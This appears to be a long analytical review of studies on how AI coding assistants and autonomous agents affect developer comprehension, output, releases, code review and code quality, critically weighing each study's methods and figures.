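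The students mostly accepted this trade-off. Those who had used the agent recognised that they understood their code less, but still preferred it. Those who had used the chatbot rated it 2.7 out of 5 for future tasks, an agent 3.9, and being able to switch between the two 4.1. One student asked what the point of learning all this was "when the AI can build it out for you".

This comparison is hard to apply elsewhere because the chatbot was restricted. An ordinary chat assistant will write a whole function on request, which would have narrowed the gap on the first task and probably the gap in understanding too. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short Java program by hand and another with an ordinary chat assistant, then planted faults in both. Participants found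 11% more of the faults in the code they had written themselves and spent 20% less time searching. So part of the loss in understanding occurs as soon as AI writes the code, even when the person directs every step, and only the rest can be attributed to agents.

Comprehension also varied with how people used the tool. Oertel and colleagues found significantly worse comprehension among participants who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task. In Balepur's agent group, the seven students who approved changes one file at a time scored 78% on the questions, while the six who accepted changes by sending the next prompt scored 62%. The seven had also done better on a web programming test before the experiment, so their reviewing may not explain the whole difference, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average.

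The time an agent saves can be lost when a person later has to work on code they don't understand. Suppose an agent saves 12.6 minutes of active time on a task, as in Chen's experiment, but whoever later has to repair the code by hand needs an extra 30 minutes to understand it. The saving disappears if such a repair is needed more than 42% of the time. If agents can make the later repairs too, people may rarely need to spend that extra time, but somebody still has to judge whether the repairs are right. In a survey described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of developers said agents had lightened their workload, but 63% found at least half of the activities involved in supervising them very or extremely demanding, especially understanding and checking work they had not written.

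### Supervised agents and unfamiliar code

The programmers in these experiments stayed with the agent, read its output and told it what to do next. The results therefore provide little evidence about the value of letting an agent work unsupervised.

The data and bug-fixing tasks in Chen's experiment were problems that OpenHands had failed to solve by itself in an earlier evaluation. With a student steering it, OpenHands solved 60% of all the tasks in the experiment correctly. This suggests that supervision helped, but the students' contribution is hard to quantify because one failure doesn't prove that an agent would always fail, and the feature tasks were new. Still, an agent left alone with problems like these would probably have lost much of its advantage over Copilot. The choice of tasks also excluded jobs that the agent could already finish unaided, where full autonomy should help most.

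Unfamiliar code probably favoured the agents. Someone new to a project needs time to find their way around it, which an agent can do quickly, and knows little about it that the agent does not. Robbes and colleagues describe a study by Kumar and colleagues of 19 developers using Cursor, in which the main barrier to using the agent well was its lack of unwritten knowledge. That lack was also one of the likely causes of METR's slowdown. In Chen's study, inexperience with agents worked against the agent, since the students knew Copilot well and were using OpenHands for the first time.

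None of the tasks lasted long enough to test maintenance over months, and the participants did not have to get their work approved by a demanding colleague. Chen's and Balepur's experiments also used models from early 2025. Newer models would probably make the agents succeed more often, but they would also improve the assistants, so the gap could widen or narrow.

Some researchers have begun to vary supervision while keeping the AI the same. In *HiLSVA* (2026), 12 people used the same agent for scientific visualisation at three levels of autonomy. On average, they answered 11.75 of 12 questions about the results correctly, so the test could barely have detected any harm from looser supervision. When they could choose the level for the final task, seven chose full autonomy and five kept some control, although they had seen little reason to doubt the agent.

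## A study of 100,000 GitHub developers across three generations of tools

Demirer and colleagues studied the records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers who took up AI tools in their own work, to see how much more they produced over several months. Experiments that last an hour or two cannot show this. The study used similar methods to estimate the effects of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, so the three can be compared. Some of the data is confidential and comes from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the study as a working paper in May 2026, without peer review, and at least one of the researchers has disclosed outside relationships that might bear on it.

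### Comparing adopters with developers a year earlier

The researchers first worked out when each developer adopted a tool. For autocomplete, they took people who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete. Microsoft's records showed when people first used Copilot's interactive agent. For Claude Code, the researchers used the date a developer first changed a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for the tool. Autonomous agents were easier to detect, because GitHub's agent opens pull requests from its own account and Codex puts its name in the label of the changes it submits.

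A busy period can lead a developer to try a new tool. To avoid attributing that extra activity to the tool, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who showed no sign of using any of the tools and who was active at the same point one year earlier. For example, someone who first used Codex on 10 September 2025 was matched with a developer who had opened a pull request on 10 September 2024. Among the candidates, the researchers chose the developer whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's.

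The study took its comparison data from a year earlier because a developer who seemed to avoid AI in 2025 might have been using it privately, or might have been less committed to programming than the adopters. But anything else that changed between the two years can look like an effect of the tool.

The researchers then divided each developer's weekly output by that developer's average before adoption. If an adopter went from 4 commits a week to 9 and her partner from 4 to 5, their gains would be 125% and 25%, and the effect would be 100 percentage points. The published figures are averages of such percentages across developers, with each developer weighted equally regardless of output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3 (+200%) and another from 20 to 24 (+20%), their average gain is 110%, although their combined output rises by only 29%.

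Few developers who used autonomous agents used them exclusively. In Microsoft's data, people who adopted an autonomous agent also increased their use of interactive agents about fivefold. Demirer and colleagues therefore divided these developers' commits. They credited the autonomous agent with commits in pull requests it had opened, and the developer with all others, including code that an interactive agent had written and the developer had committed. They then pooled the change in the developers' own commits with the results for adopters of Claude Code and Copilot's interactive agent, and treated the pooled result as the effect of interactive agents.

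The researchers used a simpler measure for autonomous agents, dividing the agent's commits by the number the developer made before adoption. They did this because the agents had produced nothing before adoption, and the developers' partners had no agents to compare them with. If a developer made ten commits a week before adoption and now gets three a week from an agent, the effect is 30%. This equals the gain in her total output only if she would have done none of the agent's work herself and the agent did not change how much other work she did.

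### Gains at each stage

Activity jumped in the first weeks after adoption, while people were trying out the tools, so Demirer and colleagues prefer the figures for weeks 21 to 30:

| Change in weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228.2% | +741.3% | +658.3% |
| Files changed | +50.8% | +187.0% | +52.4% |
| Commits | +35.9% | +109.1% | +33.6% |
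| Pull requests opened | +11.0% | +65.5% | +71.8% |
| Projects worked on | +13.6% | +25.5% | +13.8% |
| Releases | +10.2% | +20.3% | not measured |

The study's headline totals, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, come from adding up the rows. Autonomous agents contribute nothing to the 30% because the researchers did not estimate their effect on releases. One reason, given in the main text, is that these agents cannot release software themselves, which makes the effect zero by construction. Eastwood gives the same explanation in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management. But an agent's repair still reaches users when a person ships the next version. The researchers give a more convincing reason in a note: a release belongs to a whole project, and they could not divide it between agent and developer.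 For the same reason, the 20.3% for interactive agents may include some of the autonomous agents' work, since people who used both are in that column.

The release count can also overstate a developer's output. For each week, the researchers counted how many of the projects a developer had contributed to in the past 12 weeks shipped a release. A developer who contributes to more projects is credited with more releases, even if no project ships more often. With interactive agents, developers worked on 25.5% more projects, which could account for the entire rise in releases.

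The 20.3% average also covers wide differences between tools. Releases rose by 29% among adopters of Claude Code and 38% among adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent, but hardly changed among adopters of Codex or Copilot's interactive agent.

### Two tools without AI

Even when developers are well matched, the one who adopts a tool may be entering a busy period while the other is not. To see how much this could matter, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra features, and Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run. The researchers dated Docker's adoption by when a configuration file appeared, much as they did for Claude Code.

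| Change in weeks 21 to 30 | GitHub Pro | Docker |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +179.1% | +182.6% |
| Files changed | +25.8% | +67.8% |
| Commits | +14.2% | +23.3% |
| Pull requests opened | −23.4% | +22.1% |
| Projects worked on | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| Releases | +7.5% | +12.4% |

Only 1,183 people in the sample adopted GitHub Pro, and its effect on commits could easily be zero. Docker's estimate is more precise, and Demirer and colleagues treat its 23.3% effect as an upper limit on the bias. Subtracting that would still leave interactive agents with a gain of about 86 percentage points in commits. They conclude that the effects of AI tools are much larger at every stage.

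That is true of interactive agents but not of autocomplete. Docker's effect is larger than autocomplete's on files, pull requests and releases, so the method provides little evidence that autocomplete led people to ship more. For interactive agents, subtracting Docker's effect leaves a gain in releases of only 8 points, and the standard errors imply a range from about −3 to 18. This subtraction may understate AI's effect, because Docker may itself make developers more productive, and some developers who adopted it in 2025 may have started using AI at about the same time.

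The researchers also cite the company trials of Copilot as outside support, but the results agree only loosely. Cui and colleagues estimated gains of 26% in pull requests and 14% in commits, while this study estimated 11% and 36%. The trials' figures are imprecise, however.

Neither check applies to the autonomous agents' own commits and pull requests, which certainly exist. It is uncertain how much of that work would have happened without the agent.

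### Why the premium looks small in commits and large in pull requests

The results give a rough estimate of how much an autonomous agent adds for a developer who already uses an interactive one. For every 100 commits she made before using either tool, she makes 209 with the interactive agent and 243 with both, or 16% more than with the interactive agent alone. The same calculation for pull requests goes from 166 to 237, or 43% more.

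Much of this difference may arise because an autonomous agent submits each task as a pull request, while a developer working on her own project with an interactive agent can commit the changes directly, without opening one. Suppose she usually makes ten commits and opens one pull request a week. If she gives an autonomous agent an extra task and it returns a pull request with three commits, her commits rise by 30% and her pull requests by 100%. If she instead does the task with an interactive agent and makes the three commits directly, her commits still rise by 30%, but her pull requests don't increase.

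The adopters' records fit this explanation. Before they started using autonomous agents, they averaged 5.5 commits a week but only 0.6 pull requests, so one extra pull request is a much larger percentage increase than one extra commit.

Demirer and colleagues interpret the 71.8% as a sign that autonomous agents are particularly effective at producing pull requests. But they counted pull requests when the agent opened them, including any that reviewers later rejected. Chance could also explain the difference between the 71.8% and the 65.5% for interactive agents.

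The commit figure may be too low. The researchers recognised an agent's commits by their identifying codes, but many projects combine all the commits in a pull request into a single new commit, with a new code, when they accept it. Some of Codex's work may therefore have been counted as the developer's own, and so as a gain from interactive agents.

The premium also shrinks as developers get busier. The researchers divided them into quarters by how many commits they made before adoption:

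| Gain in commits | Least active quarter | Second | Third | Most active quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +85% | +26% | +21% | +21% |
| Interactive agents | +217% | +113% | +79% | +62% |
| Autonomous agents | +105% | +35% | +17% | +7% |

The least active quarter of developers averaged 0.3 commits a week before they adopted an autonomous agent, so their gain of 105% is roughly one extra commit every three weeks. The most active quarter had averaged 20 a week, and the agent added one or two. By the same arithmetic as before, an autonomous agent gives these most active developers about 4% more commits than an interactive agent alone.

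The 62% for interactive agents may be too high. In an appendix, Demirer and colleagues first estimated the change in the number of commits, then converted it to a percentage, and found a gain of 25% for the second-busiest tenth of developers and 12% for the busiest. The gap between the two kinds of agent would then be much narrower for busy developers, but the autonomous agent's 7% would still be a small addition.

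All of these premiums assume that the autonomous agent's commits replaced none that the developer would otherwise have made. If half of its 34 commits replaced ones she would have made with the interactive agent, she would have reached 226 without it, and the premium would be 7% instead of 16%. If all 34 did, there would be no premium in commits, although she might still have saved time. The method can also understate the premium, because if the autonomous agent frees time that a developer spends on more work of her own, the study credits that work to the interactive agent.

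### How gains shrink on the way to a release

Demirer and colleagues explain attenuation with a model of software production in six stages, which are the rows of the results table. At each stage after the first, people combine what arrives from the stage before with effort of their own, such as reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions. Suppose that AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while the effort at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage then grows by the factor

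[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

For small changes, a stage produces θ% more output for each 1% more input it receives. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra input can make up for a shortage of effort. At σ = 0, input and effort are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is 1 or more, enough extra code could make up for any shortage of effort in the review stage.

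The researchers fitted the values to the autocomplete results because autocomplete helps only with writing lines, and any later gain must come from that help. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3.

With these values, the calculation is easier to follow in terms of 1/A³. At each stage, the model multiplies this number by 0.75 and adds 0.25. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228.2%, so A is 3.282 and 1/A³ is 0.028. For files, the result is 0.75 × 0.028 + 0.25 = 0.271. The cube root of 1/0.271 is about 1.545, so the model predicts 54.5% more files. Repeating the step gives the other predictions:

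| Stage | 1/A³ | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 0.028 | (starting point) | 228.2% |
| Files | 0.271 | 54.5% | 50.8% |
| Commits | 0.453 | 30.2% | 35.9% |
| Pull requests | 0.590 | 19.2% | 11.0% |
| Projects | 0.693 | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Releases | 0.769 | 9.1% | 10.2% |

Most of the loss comes at the first step, where the number of files could rise by only 59% even if a tool wrote unlimited code. In that case, 1/A³ would fall to zero and the next value would be 0.25, and the cube root of 1/0.25 is 1.59. Releases, the last stage, would rise by about 9.5%, hardly more than the 9.1% that the model predicts for the autocomplete of 2022.

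The model's close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers adjusted two numbers to match five results. They call the model highly stylised, and it holds people's effort fixed at every later stage, although a developer who spends less time typing could spend more time reviewing. The placebo tests raise a more serious doubt. Docker's effects also shrink, from 183% for lines of code to 12% for releases, so the method can produce this pattern without any AI. If much of autocomplete's 228% gain in code comes from the same kind of bias, the true gain was far smaller and the model greatly overstates how much of it was lost.

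Agents can also write longer code for the same job, which inflates the first rows of the table. Demirer and colleagues reply that longer code cannot inflate commits, pull requests or releases, and that gains still shrink from each of these stages to the next. For interactive agents, the gain falls from 109% for commits to 65.5% for pull requests and 20.3% for releases. The evidence that gains shrink is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact value of σ.

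### Why it matters where a tool enters

In this model, a tool that helps late in the process can raise releases more than a far more powerful one that helps early. Doubling the lines of code raises releases by only 8% because the gain has to pass through five stages, while doubling pull requests raises them by 25% because only two stages remain. A tool that raised pull requests by just 30% would add 13% to releases, more than unlimited code would.

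In the model, the main advantage of an autonomous agent is that it carries the work through to the pull request. That is two stages further than an interactive agent, which can only help the developer with her commits and pull requests.

To test whether agents help at the later stages, the researchers estimated how much commits and pull requests would have risen if the agents had only written more lines of code. For interactive agents, the model predicts about 32% more commits and 20% more pull requests, far below the measured 109% and 65.5%. The predictions for autonomous agents are about the same. Their measured increase in commits, 33.6%, is close to the prediction, but pull requests rose by 71.8%.

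That surplus does not seem to carry over to the next stage. According to the model, a 71.8% increase in ordinary pull requests should lead to about 36% more projects, but the measured increase for autonomous agents is 13.8%. Perhaps a typical agent's pull request contributes less than a developer's, or reviewers reject more agent pull requests, or developers mostly use agents on projects they already have. Nobody has measured the effect on releases, but the model predicts an increase of about 22% when calculated from pull requests and 10% when calculated from projects.

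A computer scientist blogging at Muratbuffalo (2026) doubts that programming resembles a production line, since one commit often changes fifty files. The blogger applies Amdahl's law to the results and finds that AI speeds up only about 35% of the work of shipping software. Even infinitely fast tools could then raise releases by at most about 54%, because 1/(1 − 0.35) is 1.54. The share is almost the same for all three generations of tools, which the blogger takes as a sign that coding is a fixed part of the job. But the calculation for autonomous agents uses the totals of 180% and 30%, and the 30% includes no separate estimate for those agents.

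Demirer and colleagues are more optimistic, because they expect AI to take over more of the later stages as it improves. Demirer told Eastwood that the present bottlenecks reflect ways of working that predate AI. He suggests smaller teams, which need less coordination, and more people for merging, releasing and maintaining software. If he is right, some of the gains from autonomous agents will come only after companies reorganise, and a study of the first adopters would miss those gains.

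### Who adopted, and when

The adopters chose their own tools, and the matching cannot remove every difference between them. Commits rose by 199% among adopters of Claude Code but only 43% among adopters of Copilot's interactive agent. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell how much of that gap is due to the product. Claude Code runs mainly from a command line, so it may attract more skilled programmers who would gain more from any tool.

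The same problem affects the comparison between two groups of GitHub's own customers, which might otherwise be the best in the study. Those who used only its interactive agent made 43% more commits. Those who adopted its autonomous agent made 83% more commits of their own, and the agent added another 42%. Autonomy can't be credited with the whole difference, because the second group also greatly increased its use of interactive agents and may have been more enthusiastic from the start.

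The study covers only public projects. In November 2025, its method could identify 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, because the rest used it only in private projects. Of the identified developers' use of the agent, 73% was public. The researchers conclude that they have a representative picture of these developers' work. Even a representative picture of this group does not establish that it resembles the other three quarters, many of whom probably work on company software with different rules for review.

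The study also measures output but not the hours people worked, including the time they spent briefing agents and checking their work. A developer who worked weekends because she was excited by a new agent would appear more productive. If reviewing an autonomous agent's 34 extra commits took a day, the autonomy premium could be negative. The data also don't show whether the extra code was any good.

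Finally, the results cover only the tools of 2025 and their early users. The last adoptions in the sample were in December 2025, and the researchers analysed output only until early February 2026. Only developers who adopted an agent by about early September had reached week 21 by then, so the figures for weeks 21 to 30 exclude most users of GitHub's autonomous agent who joined during the autumn.

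Over those months, the effects of the two kinds of agent moved in different directions:

| Gain in commits | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive agents | +115% | +90% | +109% |
| Autonomous agents | +85% | +44% | +34% |

Better models seem to explain the late recovery for interactive agents. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the gain fell and levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Autocomplete users in 2022 got no comparable model upgrade, and their gains did not recover. For autonomous agents, the decline came mostly from Codex, while the gain from GitHub's agent rose slightly at the end. Models have continued to improve since then, so the premium may now be larger or smaller than the study estimated.

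### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four large online stores to see whether the extra software reached users. In Apple's App Store, new apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, new apps fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026, but that rise began in 2024, before coding agents were common. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

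For the first three stores, the researchers added up how much people used each month's new products in their first three months. They counted downloads for Android apps and Chrome extensions, and ratings for Apple's apps because Apple doesn't publish downloads. Total use stayed roughly level in the two phone stores and continued an earlier decline for Chrome.

The share of new products that hardly anyone used also went up. During 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps did not benefit consumers much, even those with niche needs.

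The figures do not fully support that conclusion. The share of iPhone apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but if the number of new apps rose by half, as many as before would still have reached ten ratings, and if it rose by more than half, more would have. An app can also be valuable with few users, as when a teacher writes a tool for one class.

The researchers offer two explanations for the flat totals and cannot decide between them. The extra apps may be worse, because AI has made it easy to publish an app without testing and polishing it. Or they may be just as good but compete for users' limited attention through the same search rankings and recommendations. Use may also catch up later, since a new app often needs several versions before it attracts users.

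The store figures cannot isolate the effect of autonomy because they do not show which tools the developers used. Some of the new apps may come from people with no programming background who use app-building services such as Replit and Lovable. The researchers left these services out of their analysis of developers. The stores also exclude software that companies write for their own use, so download figures would not reflect an agent's successful repairs to that software.

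## What happened in projects and companies that adopted coding agents

An agent can make one developer more productive without speeding up the project, because someone else may have to check the agent's work. Studies of whole projects and companies measure some of this effect, because colleagues who spend time reviewing write less code of their own.

### Projects that already had an AI editor

Agarwal and colleagues studied public GitHub projects in which coding agents had opened at least ten pull requests, mostly starting in mid-2025. They divided the projects by whether the files showed traces of an AI code editor, such as Cursor, before the first agent pull request. They compared each group with similar projects that had not adopted an agent. Projects with an AI editor were compared with others that had one.

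| | No AI editor | AI editor first |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted an agent | 401 | 117 |
| Comparison projects | 606 | 73 |
| Commits per month | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

The last two measures come from SonarQube, a program that checks source code without running it. It warns of likely faults, and its complexity score rises with each condition or loop, and rises more when one is nested inside another.

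The 3% is an estimate of what agents add for people who already use AI, so it is the closest thing to an autonomy premium for whole projects. But it is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 14% fewer commits to 23% more. Agarwal and colleagues looked for up to three comparison projects per adopter but ended up with 73 for all 117 adopters, so some adopters must have shared comparison projects.

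The projects with an AI editor were also much larger and more popular, with a median of 423 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) against 68. Agents did a smaller share of the work in those projects. The median project with an editor had 37 agent pull requests and 740 in total, while the median project without one had 28 and 122. If every agent pull request was extra work, agents raised the total by about 5% in projects with an editor and 30% in those without. These estimates are rough, because the medians may come from different projects and the totals may include months before the projects adopted agents, but they are close to the measured gains in commits.

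Agents may therefore have been equally useful per task in both groups, but people with an AI editor may have given them fewer tasks. Perhaps the editor was already good enough, which would mean a low premium for agents. Or perhaps large, established projects are cautious about accepting changes, whatever tools their developers use.

The month-by-month results raise another doubt. In projects with an editor, commits rose by 16% to 28% around the time of adoption, but six months later they were about 35% lower than expected from the comparison projects. Agents are unlikely to have reduced commits by a third, so these projects were probably slowing down for other reasons. Their complexity was also unusually high two months before the first agent pull request. It is hard to see how agents could then have raised it by 43%, when they opened about 5% of the pull requests and the projects added no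 more code than expected.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the contrast to diminishing returns and advise teams with an AI editor to use agents selectively. A difference in maturity would explain their data about as well.

### Gains that faded after two months

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same three researchers and two colleagues, used this method to compare 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It dated adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. By the end of that period, Cursor could edit several files at once, and its agent had become the default in February 2025. Developers use Cursor interactively, so the study does not test unsupervised work.

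In the first month, projects made 55% more commits and added three to five times as many lines of code. The gain in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, and there was no significant gain after that. Warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 42%, and both stayed high.

Many developers may have tried Cursor, become frustrated and stopped using it. He, Miller and colleagues think this is a more likely reason for the slowdown than messier code. Rises in complexity and warnings did tend to precede falls in the amount of new code, but the researchers estimate that complexity would have had to triple to cancel out Cursor's benefit, and it rose by far less. Projects did keep a gain in output in months when someone was still editing the Cursor settings, but this is weak support for their explanation because developers are also more likely to adjust their tools in busy months.

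Nearly half of the adopters showed possible traces of other AI tools, and projects in either group may have used AI without leaving a trace. The study therefore compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, which already included some AI. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer. He, Miller and colleagues warn that results may differ in companies, since volunteers can freely drop a frustrating tool, while an employer may require it and pay for better testing.

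### Three studies of companies

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of Cursor users around the time its agent became the default. Organisations that already used Cursor merged 39% more pull requests afterwards, compared with the trend among non-users, according to a summary on Cursor's own blog (Schulz, 2025, *The productivity impact of coding agents*). This comes close to comparing an interactive agent with an assistant, because these organisations already had autocomplete and chat in earlier versions of Cursor.

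But the comparison organisations did not use Cursor at all, so if Cursor's customers were also signing up more of their developers or getting better models during those months, the 39% includes those effects. The usage data came from Cursor's own product, and the company has an interest in the result.

More experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code, while junior developers accepted more autocomplete suggestions. In the trials by Cui and colleagues, recent hires and junior staff gained the most from autocomplete. Working with agents may require a different skill, such as describing a task well or judging the result quickly, but the amount of code developers accept doesn't measure how much they benefit from it.

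Everyone at Microsoft already had Copilot's autocomplete, chat and agent mode in their code editors when command-line agents spread through the company in early 2026. The baseline in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* is therefore much stronger than working without AI. The researchers studied engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the week of 5 January. They used the output of colleagues who never used either tool to predict how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without them. Over the next four months, the early users merged 24% more than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

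The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the intervals overlap widely, so there was no clear sign of it fading. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found a change of −1%. So the early users had not been pulling ahead before January, but a project that happened to start that month could still explain the gain. People who took up a new tool in its first week may also gain more from it than others would.

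Engineers who had used Copilot in their editor were more likely than other engineers to try the command-line version, but their odds of continuing to use it regularly were 12% to 15% lower. The agents were not fully autonomous in practice. One senior engineer described sending 5 to 10 clarifying prompts per task and attending meetings or reviewing other people's work during the 10 to 15 minutes each round took. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two tools.

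The longest study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analysed the work of 802 developers at a medium-sized business-software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm, which remains anonymous, supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It paid for AI tools without limits, so the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect.

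Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. The study's preferred estimate, which compares developers with their own past output and with colleagues in the same month, is 1.46 times at the level of AI use reached by April 2026. Only about 12% came when a developer started using AI. The rest grew with use, although developers who are getting more done for other reasons will also use AI more.

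Even the 1.46 estimate depends on the method. With the preferred controls, the gain averaged 22% over all months since adoption. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so people do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain in output. The age of the code mattered more. Output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which fits METR's finding of a slowdown on large, long-established projects.

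The developers mostly used Cursor and then Claude Code, and the company's own agents came into use only near the end of the study. The baseline is each developer's output before using these tools, so the study does not isolate the effect of autonomy. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while monthly output per developer rose by about 18 pull requests. If the extra spending produced all 18, each cost about $45, excluding review.

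### Who reviews the extra work

The number of pull requests at that company tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, that works out roughly as follows:

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
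|---|---|---|
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. The number of pull requests that no colleague had looked at rose ninefold. AI reviewers took over much of the checking, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

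If the company had still required written comments on 39% of pull requests, and its reviewers could have commented on no more than 65, it could have accepted about 167 pull requests instead of 310. Not every change needs a comment, but the calculation roughly indicates how much of the extra output depended on lighter review. In the attenuation model of Demirer and colleagues, human effort at the later stages stays fixed and limits the gains. This company got around that limit partly by using less human effort per change.

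When people did review AI-written changes, the reviews took longer. He, Agarwal and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision. They received 9% more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. The labelled pull requests may have been more complex in ways the researchers could not measure.

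Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organisations and prominent AI developers. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, on both AI-written and other changes. AI-written pull requests were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so it may be due to a few very productive people whose work gets little review. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

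Two busy open-source projects seem to have moved in the opposite direction. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, found that comments per pull request roughly quadrupled in vLLM and SGLang, both systems for running language models. But they counted general discussion, including comments by bots, and left out comments on specific lines of code. Both projects were also gaining contributors quickly, and the study has no comparison group.

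Review matters more as agents become more autonomous. A developer who steers an interactive agent has usually seen at least some of the code before submitting it. When an autonomous agent submits its own work, the reviewer may be the first person to see the code, and a careless review could mean that no one has read it closely.

### How many agent pull requests get merged

Projects accept most agent pull requests, though somewhat fewer than human ones. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) gives merge rates of 76.8% for agents and 82.8% for people. The agents' average combines very different tools, as Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found in 489 popular Python projects:

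| Agent | Pull requests closed | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% |

Together, these agents had a merge rate of 77%, or 55% without Codex. The agents worked on different projects and tasks, so the ranking does not show which one writes the best code. Merge rates also depend on whether developers inspect an agent's work before submitting it, because otherwise the agent's failures count too.

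A merged pull request may still have taken a lot of human work. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), Watanabe and colleagues found that projects merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but nearly half only after a person had revised them. Human review also varied by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that among 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, Copilot's drew the most human reviews and requests for changes, while Claude Code's waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours.

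Some pull requests may be judged only by the developer who wrote them. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, checked 2,019 pull requests by developers who used Claude Code. The developers merged 95% of them themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical wait before merging was under half an hour. For developers like these, a high merge rate mainly means that they kept their own work.

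Hua tested whether a better model raises output by studying a sudden loss of access to one. In June 2026, a US export-control order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Their merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3. They already merged over 90% of their pull requests, so the rate had little room to rise.

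The number of merged pull requests has no such ceiling. In the week after a new Claude model came out, developers who switched to it merged 2.4% more than those who did not, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. If better models quickly led to much more finished work, some increase should have been detectable, though a week may be too short for people to change how they work. This result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that the autonomy premium grows as fast as scores on coding tests.

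### Why the studies disagree about quality

Complexity and warnings rose after projects adopted agents, but the company studies found no sharp increase in reversals. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly at the firm with the doubling target, and Schulz reports no significant change among Cursor's customers. Kraishan found that projects reversed 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the rate for human pull requests. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number from humans and found that the agents' changes were no more likely to introduce bugs than the humans' changes.

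These results can all be true because they measure different kinds of damage. Suppose an agent fixes the missing row in a spreadsheet export by adding three nested special cases. The export works, so nobody reverses the change, but the next developer needs an extra hour to understand it. SonarQube would record the added complexity immediately. A count of reversals includes only mistakes that someone notices and chooses to undo, and many developers would fix the fault in a new pull request instead.

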